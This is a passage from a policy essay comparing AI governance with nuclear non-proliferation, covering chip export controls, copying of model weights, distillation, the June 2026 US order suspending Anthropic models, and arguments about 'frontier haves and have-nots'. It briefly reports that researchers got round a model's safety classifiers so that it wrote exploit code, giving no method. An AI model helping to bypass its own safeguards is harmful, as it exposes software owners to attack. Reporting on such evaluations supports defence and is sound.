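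The most serious limit is that anyone who obtains a model's finished weights can skip the training run and use the model with far less compute than training took. Leaked bomb designs, by contrast, have done limited damage because whoever obtains one still needs uranium. Sastry and colleagues admit that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of weights.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn go further and argue that AI has no excludable input at all. They accept that compute comes closest, but they point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, call the dominance of a few Western and Asian firms temporary, and expect better methods to reduce the need for chips. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without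 them. In their view, export controls on AI can only delay rivals from catching up.

The nuclear cartel had less control than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. They say nuclear technology depends on finite and geographically concentrated raw materials, but uranium ore turned out to be common. Enriched uranium is scarce because few countries have the plants to make it, just as advanced chips are scarce because few companies can make them. A. Q. Khan's network smuggled centrifuge parts for well over a decade, and South Africa developed its own enrichment method while under an embargo. If smuggling and imitation show that an input can't be withheld, then enriched uranium can't be withheld either.

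Their point about software is stronger. Controlling fissile material controls the bomb because every bomb contains some, but a model doesn't contain the chips that trained it. Even if a government controlled every advanced chip in the world, anyone who already had a copy of a model and a modest number of older chips could still run it.

### Four years of chip controls

American policy since 2022 has been an imperfect test of either view because it has changed repeatedly. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, dates the first broad restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to 7 October 2022. In January 2025 the bureau published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. Four months later, the Trump administration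 announced that it would not enforce the framework.

In January 2026 the bureau relaxed the controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of some chips to China. It limited a chip's shipments to China and Macau to half of what its maker shipped to customers in the United States. No government has offered to sell weapons-grade uranium to a rival on similar terms. Either officials did not see these chips as equivalent to fissile material, or they wanted the trade enough to accept the risk.

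Chinese developers also had two ways around the controls. One was to buy smuggled chips. American authorities cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information and the New York Times. Enforcement is still contentious in Washington. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips that involved Nvidia.

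The other way, which was legal, was to rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, put China's computing power from foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh writes that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing this way, and that it was vital for training the company's Kimi K3 model.

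The United States moved to close this route in November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company.

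The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far too few for frontier training. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence. Parekh adds that Nvidia stopped all sales to China on 17 November, and that the rule stayed in place after Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive later that month.

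The rented chips were easier to take away than smuggled ones would have been, because they were in countries where the US could enforce its rules on their owners. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. But it still has the models it trained on rented chips, much as India kept the plutonium from the reactor Canada had provided.

### What China has of its own

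Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. They think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, since export controls limit the most important ways it could expand.

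*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The campus is among the largest AI data centres in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that the computers inside could draw 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held. The three buildings in operation have computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

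Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye count each one as 0.76 of an H100, so together they would equal about 690,000 H100s. Colossus 2 alone has more than that. By this measure the controls have worked, and chips have been at least as easy to withhold as centrifuges were.

The estimate also shows that outsiders can roughly count chips without permission. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the true figure could be less than half or nearly twice their central estimate. That is precise enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2. Enforcing a treaty limit would require more precision, so inspectors would have to go inside and count the chips, as they do with uranium.

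Chinese companies are replacing imported chips, as Horowitz and Kahn expected. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, treats this as confirmation that China has moved from planning to building. Horinger has about 113,000 older Huawei chips. Hart also reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist, and Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia's. American rules keep changing, which gives Chinese buyers a good reason to find another supplier, even a worse one.

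### Why a large gap in chips has produced a small gap in models

With so much less computing power, China might be expected to have much worse models. Yet by Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grew to 93 days by 3 December simply because no better open-weight model appeared in between. These are some of the lags he calculated for the day each model's weights became public:

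| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The lag has shown no clear trend since 2024, through several rounds of tightening and loosening chip controls. The longest lag in the table belongs to Amazon, which can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. The lag of open-weight models is evidently a poor measure of what chip controls achieve, because it also depends on which companies choose to release the weights of their best models, and most leading American developers don't.

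Other measures give broadly similar results. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) warns against judging models from different years by a single set of tests, since each test suits the period in which it was designed. But it also finds that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that have made Anthropic a lot of money.

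Open-weight models are further behind closed ones in hacking, one of the abilities that governments most want to restrict. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, matches the scores that closed models reached six to seven months earlier. How much a few months matter depends on how fast frontier models improve, but the delay is much shorter than the one suppliers imposed on most nuclear programmes.

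One explanation for the short lag is that the controls had gaps. Chinese developers could rent chips, buy smuggled ones and train on the outputs of American models, and all three became much harder only in the past year or so. If so, the record to date shows what weak controls can do, and a stricter test began in November 2026. Parekh reports that DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the best Chinese models might fall nine months behind, instead of three to six, if American companies completely stopped them from learning from American outputs.

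Another explanation is that a country can use most of its computing power for things other than its best model. A shortage of chips may first limit how many customers a developer can serve and how many experiments it can run, and only later affect its leading model. Both explanations are probably partly right. Either way, a country nine months behind is at a real disadvantage, but it would still be building models that would have been at the frontier within the past year.

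Both sides of the argument predicted something close to this. Sastry and colleagues expected controls to buy time, and so did Horowitz and Kahn. The policy researcher Helen Toner bases her advice on the same expectation. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she recommends that society use the months before a dangerous ability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer" to prepare defences. That is sensible if the danger is misuse by criminals, but less useful for a government that hopes to keep a permanent lead.

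### The second copy

Each additional bomb takes a state nearly as much material as its first. To produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapons grade, an enrichment plant must process about six more tonnes of natural uranium and perform about 5,400 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment, and inspectors can look for both.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying leaves the original intact, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fifteen days before the American rule on rented chips took effect, so the rule can make Moonshot's next model harder to train but cannot take this one away from anyone.

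Chips still limit how much a country can do with its copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so that terabyte would need at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight each. Suppose, for illustration, that such a pair can serve 200 people at once. One pair would be enough for a laboratory or a small ministry. Serving a million people at once would take 5,000 pairs, or 80,000 chips, which is about as much computing power as all of Horinger has. A country short of chips can therefore have a good model and still be unable to give most of its people much use of it.

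Unpublished weights can still be stolen. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks security from level one to level five, and only the highest levels are meant to stop the best state hackers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, judged that no AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies have since had two years, and more reason, to improve. The atomic secrets that a spy stole in 1945 saved Soviet engineers some time, but they still needed four years to build their plants and produce a bomb, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only computers to run them on.

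Distillation is easier than theft, because a customer needs only the model's answers, but it usually produces a weaker model. By contrast, a country that imports electricity from a nuclear reactor learns nothing about building one. Parekh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models now put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. These measures are difficult because the answers that teach another model best are the good answers that honest customers pay for.

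Tying weights to hardware may make copies of them harder to use. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes encrypted weights that a chip unlocks only inside a protected area, a feature Nvidia first offered on the H100. The company Taalas goes further and builds a model's weights permanently into the chip. A government could count and track such chips much as it tracks centrifuges. But the seller can't update the model on such a chip, and can't easily take it back once a customer has the chip. Neither method restricts the use of weights that are already public.

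Governments could instead ban the publication of model weights. Mozilla notes that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound Moonshot anyway. The November rule also formally abolished the export category for model weights, which the bureau had created in January 2025 but never enforced.

### Access that its owner can end

Owners have much firmer control over a model if they keep the weights and offer only hosted access. As TRT World puts it, a customer with hosted access "does not take the model home", so the owner can limit or end the customer's use at any time.

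Nuclear exporters have never had this much control. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 test, but the reactor it had supplied stayed in India and kept running. Fuel gives a supplier more power than a reactor does, because the customer has to keep buying it, but cutting off fuel takes effect slowly. A power reactor like Bushehr typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, so Iran would have months to respond if Russia stopped deliveries. A cautious government can also store several years' worth of fuel, whereas it can't stockpile an AI's answers to questions it hasn't thought of yet.

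A cutoff of hosted access takes effect at once and can apply to one account or the whole world. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for all customers. A company can enforce such a cutoff by changing its own settings, whereas enforcing chip controls takes customs officers, satellite images and the cooperation of several governments. The hard part is knowing who the customers are, since a banned user may sign up through someone else.

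The holder of a particular AI model can withhold it more completely than a state can withhold fissile material, but holders are less able to keep others from having a similar model. A bank in Lisbon that lost access to its hosted model overnight could switch to another company's, if that company and its government were willing. It could also download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nobody can take back, but it would need a few servers to run it.

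## Who has been denied frontier AI so far, and why?

On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using the model Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic switched it off, so any bank in Lisbon that used it lost access overnight. The Biden administration had also tried to limit Portugal's access to AI in January 2025, when it put the country in the second of three tiers, one below Spain.

### Three tiers of countries

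The tiers were part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration announced a week before it left office. They determined how many advanced chips a country could buy and who could hold the weights of the strongest closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
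|---|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limit | Companies based there could hold them |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil | About 50,000 H100s per country up to 2027, with exceptions | Only with a licence |
| Third | About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | None | None |

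Fifty thousand H100s is less computing power than Huawei has at Horinger, so a second-tier country that wanted to compete at the frontier would soon have needed more. There were three ways to get more. Each buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without counting against the national allowance. A government that matched American export controls and security rules could sign an agreement that doubled its allowance. Large American cloud companies could get approval to exceed the allowance if they kept at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier.

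The rule exempted open-weight models and did not restrict access to hosted models, so the bank in Lisbon could have kept using American models over the internet. Portugal, however, would have found it harder to build or host models. No government has come closer to writing a class system for AI into law. The rule was more flexible than the NPT, whose classes are fixed, because a country could negotiate its way into a higher class.

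Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second tier. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. India negotiated, and in February 2025 Narendra Modi and Donald Trump agreed that their governments would draw up a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. Traders in Singapore were suspected of passing chips on to China. Prosecutors there charged three men with fraud that month over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

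On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule, so the national allowances never blocked any chip purchases. The administration said the tiers would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-class status.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The next major restriction came from a company, Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Such a model could help criminals break into software as well as help defenders repair it.

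Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. AWS offered the model from a single region, in northern Virginia, to organisations on an initial list (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

A few foreign institutions also received access or an offer of it. Britain's AI Security Institute received access and published an evaluation in April, according to *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, and by early June the EU had an offer of access after talks with Anthropic. OpenAI also limited the release of its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but decided to let the European Commission use it. Chatham House wrote that "the rest of the world is excluded"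 from these capabilities. It worried that most governments and central banks would come to depend on American firms for their security, and urged middle powers to coordinate their response.

Countries without access still received part of the benefit. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer, whatever country they live in. The developers of OpenBSD and Linux had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in its announcement. Software that only one country uses, such as the code behind a national tax office, benefits less because nobody with the model is likely to look at it.

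On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding to the group about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A short Latent Space news item, also titled *Expanding Project Glasswing*, relies on unnamed sources and lists NATO, Samsung and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance among those due to get access.

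The number of organisations with access had roughly quadrupled in eight weeks, though the great majority of countries still had none. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It was trying to give defenders a head start and did not expect to keep the capability scarce for long.

### The order of 12 June

Some accounts confuse what Anthropic withheld in April with what the government restricted in June. These were different models:

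| Model | Announced | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The general public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | The general public |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Organisations that pass vetting |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. This let it sell a Mythos-class model to the public two months after it had judged the first one too dangerous to release.

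Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the order included its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on.

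Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the June order covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a bank in Lisbon. The Diffusion Rule would have let Germany and Japan buy chips almost freely, but the June order made no exception for allies and barred Germans from using Fable 5 just as it barred Russians.

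The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

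If those tests are sound, the government barred foreigners from Fable 5 because of something they could also do with a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong.

Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* says the relationship had "ruptured". Nothing public shows that the order was retaliation. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. This suggests that officials were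 worried about more than one company, although the article describes a request to OpenAI rather than an export ban.

Some American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to them, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models, share information about misuse and set aside computing power for government research. In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with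 officials on future releases. He said publicly that the aim had been to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The published commitments are all to the American government, although most of the people named in the order were foreign users.

### Who is still shut out

Anthropic has since moved from invitations to applications. Security teams have been able to apply for three levels of access since 6 October, and life scientists have a separate programme. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as in June, in which one underlying model is offered as Fable to all users and as Mythos to organisations that qualify. Foreign applicants may have found it harder to get access for part of the year. *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), on the personal website mythos.one, says that as of September only American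 organisations could get the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's own notice mentions only "vetted organizations".

Ordinary users miss very little by having Fable 5.2 instead of Mythos 5.2, except in hacking and biology. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The two models also cost the same. The difference matters more in the two excepted fields. For example, a hospital that wants to test its own network may find that Fable refuses to help, and it then has to persuade an American company that it is trustworthy.

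Companies under Chinese control face a much firmer refusal. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from China or other countries it does not supply, wherever they are based. This exclusion has no end date and depends on who owns the customer rather than on what the customer does. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei counted turning such customers away among Anthropic's safety decisions. The exclusion also fits his view, quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

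On 30 November, Amodei announced a different kind of restriction. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the pause is to last until the classifiers that catch misuse improve, and that it does not affect models already on sale. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January.

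The pause applies equally to Americans and foreigners. But if it lasts, the best model the public can buy will fall further behind the best model in existence. Anthropic's own staff may not be far ahead of the public, because the company has also limited internal use of one frontier model while it does more tests.

### Three reasons to expect narrower access

Anton Leicht predicted much of this in *Cut Off*, before the June order. He argued that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective because of security concerns, a shortage of compute and the American government's interest in leverage.

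On security, he expects developers to release each dangerous new model in stages, beginning with trusted defenders. He thinks governments will then see the advantages and make this voluntary practice a rule. Intelligence agencies have a further motive for such a rule. If the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, already knows of flaws that a new model can find, it would want to exploit them before others fix them.

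Leicht also thinks distillation will push developers to restrict access, even to models that pose little danger. If a developer spends heavily on research and others can copy the results within six months, it has little time to earn the money back. He expects stricter identity checks, tighter limits on ordinary accounts, and conditions that depend on the customer's location.

Leicht argues that AI's need for compute makes it unlike earlier software. Another copy of Windows cost Microsoft almost nothing to produce, so a large market such as Europe could count on being served. Every answer from a frontier model, however, uses chips that could be serving another customer. Better methods make any given level of ability cheaper, but he argues that this doesn't help a country that needs the best model, because each new frontier model costs more than the last. If there are too few chips to meet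 demand, the US government might give American firms priority access to frontier models.

Leicht adds that once officials control access for good reasons, they may use that control for other ones. The Trump administration tends to mix unrelated disputes, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to get its way on trade. A country could meet every security requirement and still lose a model because of a quarrel about food standards. Leicht warns of a division into "frontier haves and have-nots". He expects a new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted American firms, then to companies that pass strict checks, and months later to everyone else in limited form.

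The June order supports Leicht's argument about security, and it came only weeks after he made it. His timetable also looks about right. The public got a Mythos-class model two months after Anthropic announced the first one. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back for four months, presumably counting from before the announcement. But Leicht also feared that start-ups might never again get direct access to new models for their own software, and they still have it. Fable 5 was available that way from its launch, except during the shutdown, and Fable 5.2 is too.

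The evidence on compute is weaker. After the initial free credits, Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Seven months later, Mythos 5.2, a better model, costs $8 and $40, a 68% drop. Price is not the same as cost, and a newer model may use more tokens on the same task. Still, a company without enough chips to serve its customers would normally raise its prices.

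The American government has so far used its control over frontier models as leverage to extract promises from Anthropic, and none of the published conditions required anything of another country. The Diffusion Rule did offer more chips to governments that copied American controls, but the Trump administration abandoned it. Leicht's prediction may still come true, since the government has learned that it can switch off a model with a letter and may later use that power to seek concessions from other countries.

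### Three reasons to keep selling

Developers also have strong reasons to sell to foreigners, including revenue. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and its new shareholders will want it to grow. Much of that growth has to come from abroad. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, plans to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries and build products on it for banks and hospitals. Anthropic has also opened an office in Seoul. A contract like Tata's is worth less if the customer's employees can suddenly lose access to the best model because of their nationality.

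Investors do not always react badly when an AI company shows restraint. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic had delayed a future product while keeping all its current ones on sale. Investors would probably have reacted less favorably if it had refused to serve half the world.

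Competition also makes it hard for one company to exclude anyone for long, because a customer that Anthropic turns away can go to OpenAI or Google. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The exception is when rivals have the same worry, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did about hacking in the spring.

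A government can restrict all its companies at once, so an American order threatens foreign users more than any one company's policy does. But the longer such an order lasted, the more foreign customers would switch to Chinese open-weight models.

Leicht and the optimists disagree most directly about market size. He grants that new customers bring goodwill and future revenue, but thinks a shortage of chips makes any one buyer much less important. That is right in the short run, when the number of chips is fixed, but less convincing over a few years, because paying customers finance more chips. If Europe will pay as much as America, a developer has a strong reason to build enough capacity to serve both.

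Poorer countries have less to bargain with. If frontier models stay expensive, these countries may be unable to afford them, and lifting export controls would not change that. If a rule gave American firms priority for computing power, foreign buyers could be denied it even when they offered a higher price.

### How much does an 18-day ban prove?

The June order shows that the American government can cut almost the whole world off from a frontier model in one evening, without a public hearing or a written account of the danger. Users in allied countries were no better protected than anyone else. Before June, a European ministry could regard such a cutoff as a remote possibility. A ministry that now builds an important service on a single American model should know that it is taking this risk.

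The order is much weaker evidence that the holders of frontier AI want to keep it from others permanently. Officials were reacting to a suspected flaw in the safeguards, and they dropped the ban when Anthropic changed the safeguards. They also let foreigners keep using Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model, which they probably would not have done if they had wanted to hold other countries back. The ban lasted 18 days, and restoring the service took one more. During that time, a user in Lisbon lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next-best model available. That is a nuisance for most work, but 19 days could be a long time for someone defending a network against an attacker with a better model.

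Britain lost access to American atomic secrets in 1946 and regained it only 12 years later, once it had its own hydrogen bomb. Foreign users of Fable 5 regained access in under three weeks without building anything, because the company that supplied them wanted them back and could bargain with the government on its own behalf.

The ban might have lasted longer if it had hurt fewer Americans. Anthropic had told the public that it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It could not tell which users were foreign, so its American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and to prepare to block them. If AI companies and their customers follow this advice, the next order could cut off only foreigners, and the government would hear far fewer complaints from American voters.

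## Is AI something a country either has or lacks?

When foreign users lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, but a state without a nuclear weapon has no comparable substitute. Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, think this difference undermines the nuclear comparison. They argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary ("you either have them or you don't"), whereas AI, like combustion engines or aircraft carriers, becomes more valuable as it performs better.

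If they are right, very few countries will lack AI the way Brazil lacks nuclear weapons. Most will have AI that is worse than the best, and how much they lose will depend on how much worse it is and what they use it for.

### Why a crude bomb is enough

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, released less than a tenth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but it changed how other governments dealt with the country because they had to allow for the chance that it could one day destroy a city. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 as a sign of how much even a first, simple weapon matters. By contrast, no government has gone to war to keep another country from acquiring a language model less capable than the best ones.

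A crude bomb is enough because it threatens a city, and no country has a reliable defence against every way of delivering it. It doesn't have to defeat a better bomb, so a government with thousands of modern warheads still has to fear a rival with ten old ones.

Calling nuclear status "binary" is a slight exaggeration, since a weapon is worth little if its owner can't deliver it or an enemy can destroy it first. Ukraine, for instance, could not launch the warheads it inherited. The Americans and Soviets built tens of thousands of warheads partly because they thought numbers and accuracy mattered. But the first usable weapon changes a state's position far more than the hundredth does.

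### A technology with many uses

Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear fission has one dominant military use and one large civilian use. People use AI to write software, translate, read medical scans, plan deliveries and look for new drugs. A country may be well supplied for some of these purposes and badly supplied for others. For example, a free open-weight model may translate a tax form as well as the world's best model but be much worse at finding flaws in the tax office's software.

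They conclude from this generality that a government can't limit the important uses of AI by controlling a few frontier companies if open models that trail the frontier are good enough for most business uses, for crime and for core military work such as logistics and intelligence. States would also have less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

But AI's generality can also make it worse to be behind. A country without nuclear reactors mostly pays more for electricity, while a country with poor AI might lose a little in every industry. It would also feel the effects of other countries' AI whether or not it used any itself. Leicht argues that foreign companies with better AI will undercut its exporters, and that criminals with better AI will attack its citizens.

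### When second best is not good enough

Leicht's essay "Beware the Permanent Periphery" gives the main reply to the view that AI is a matter of degree. He argues that in some contests AI models compete directly against each other, so no fixed level of ability is good enough. His examples are cyberattack and defence, financial trading, and providing services on a large scale. If two investment funds spot the same mispriced share, the faster one takes the profit. The slower one may get nothing, even if its model would have beaten every fund in the world a year earlier. By contrast, when a hospital uses AI to read scans, its patients are no worse off if another hospital has a better model.

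AI is harder on follower countries than nuclear weapons in one way, because they can't settle for a fixed level of capability. A small nuclear power can stop competing once it has a usable deterrent, but a bank defending its network has to keep upgrading its defenses as attackers' models improve.

Leicht also thinks small leads could compound. In late May 2026, a few American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model, and they reportedly used it only to strengthen their defences. He expects later models to have more profitable uses, such as research, cutting production costs and industrial espionage, and he warns that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could then grow quickly.

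A country that gets AI advances late will fall further behind only if the delay lengthens or the leader turns its temporary advantage into something lasting, such as patents, customers or more chips. Suppose AI makes every economy that uses it grow by 6% a year, and one country gets each advance two months late. That country will stay about 1% poorer than it would have been without the delay. If the leader instead grew by 6% a year and the follower by 5%, the leader would pull 21% ahead in 20 years.

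Leicht gives two reasons to expect the delay to lengthen. Frontier developers' lead in money and chips over the companies chasing them is growing, and Chinese companies seem to him to be giving up on open release. Moonshot's decision to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November counts against the second reason, though one company's decision doesn't settle the question.

Life on the periphery, as Leicht describes it, is also milder than the word "have-not" suggests. He expects countries there to keep getting richer and healthier, but more slowly than those at the frontier, until they have little that the leaders want and little power to resist them. He compares them to an eighteenth-century society that improves its sailing ships, sits out the Industrial Revolution and one day meets a steel-hulled steamship. That society is decades behind, and Leicht thinks a middle power could fall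 that far back if it shut out American AI to protect its own industry. The comparison is of little use for judging a country whose models are only a few months behind the frontier.

Militaries that copy others' innovations sometimes do well. Ryan (2026) writes in *Fast Following* that lessons in modern war now spread within weeks, and that armed forces need to get good at copying and improving what has worked for others. An army can learn a new drone tactic by watching the enemy use it, but it can't get a new AI model that way. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, comes close if the other model's owner sells access to it.

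### One generation of hackers

The best recent evidence that a modest lead can matter a great deal comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-5.6 had been OpenAI's newest model in late June, so the newer models' lead was about five months at most.

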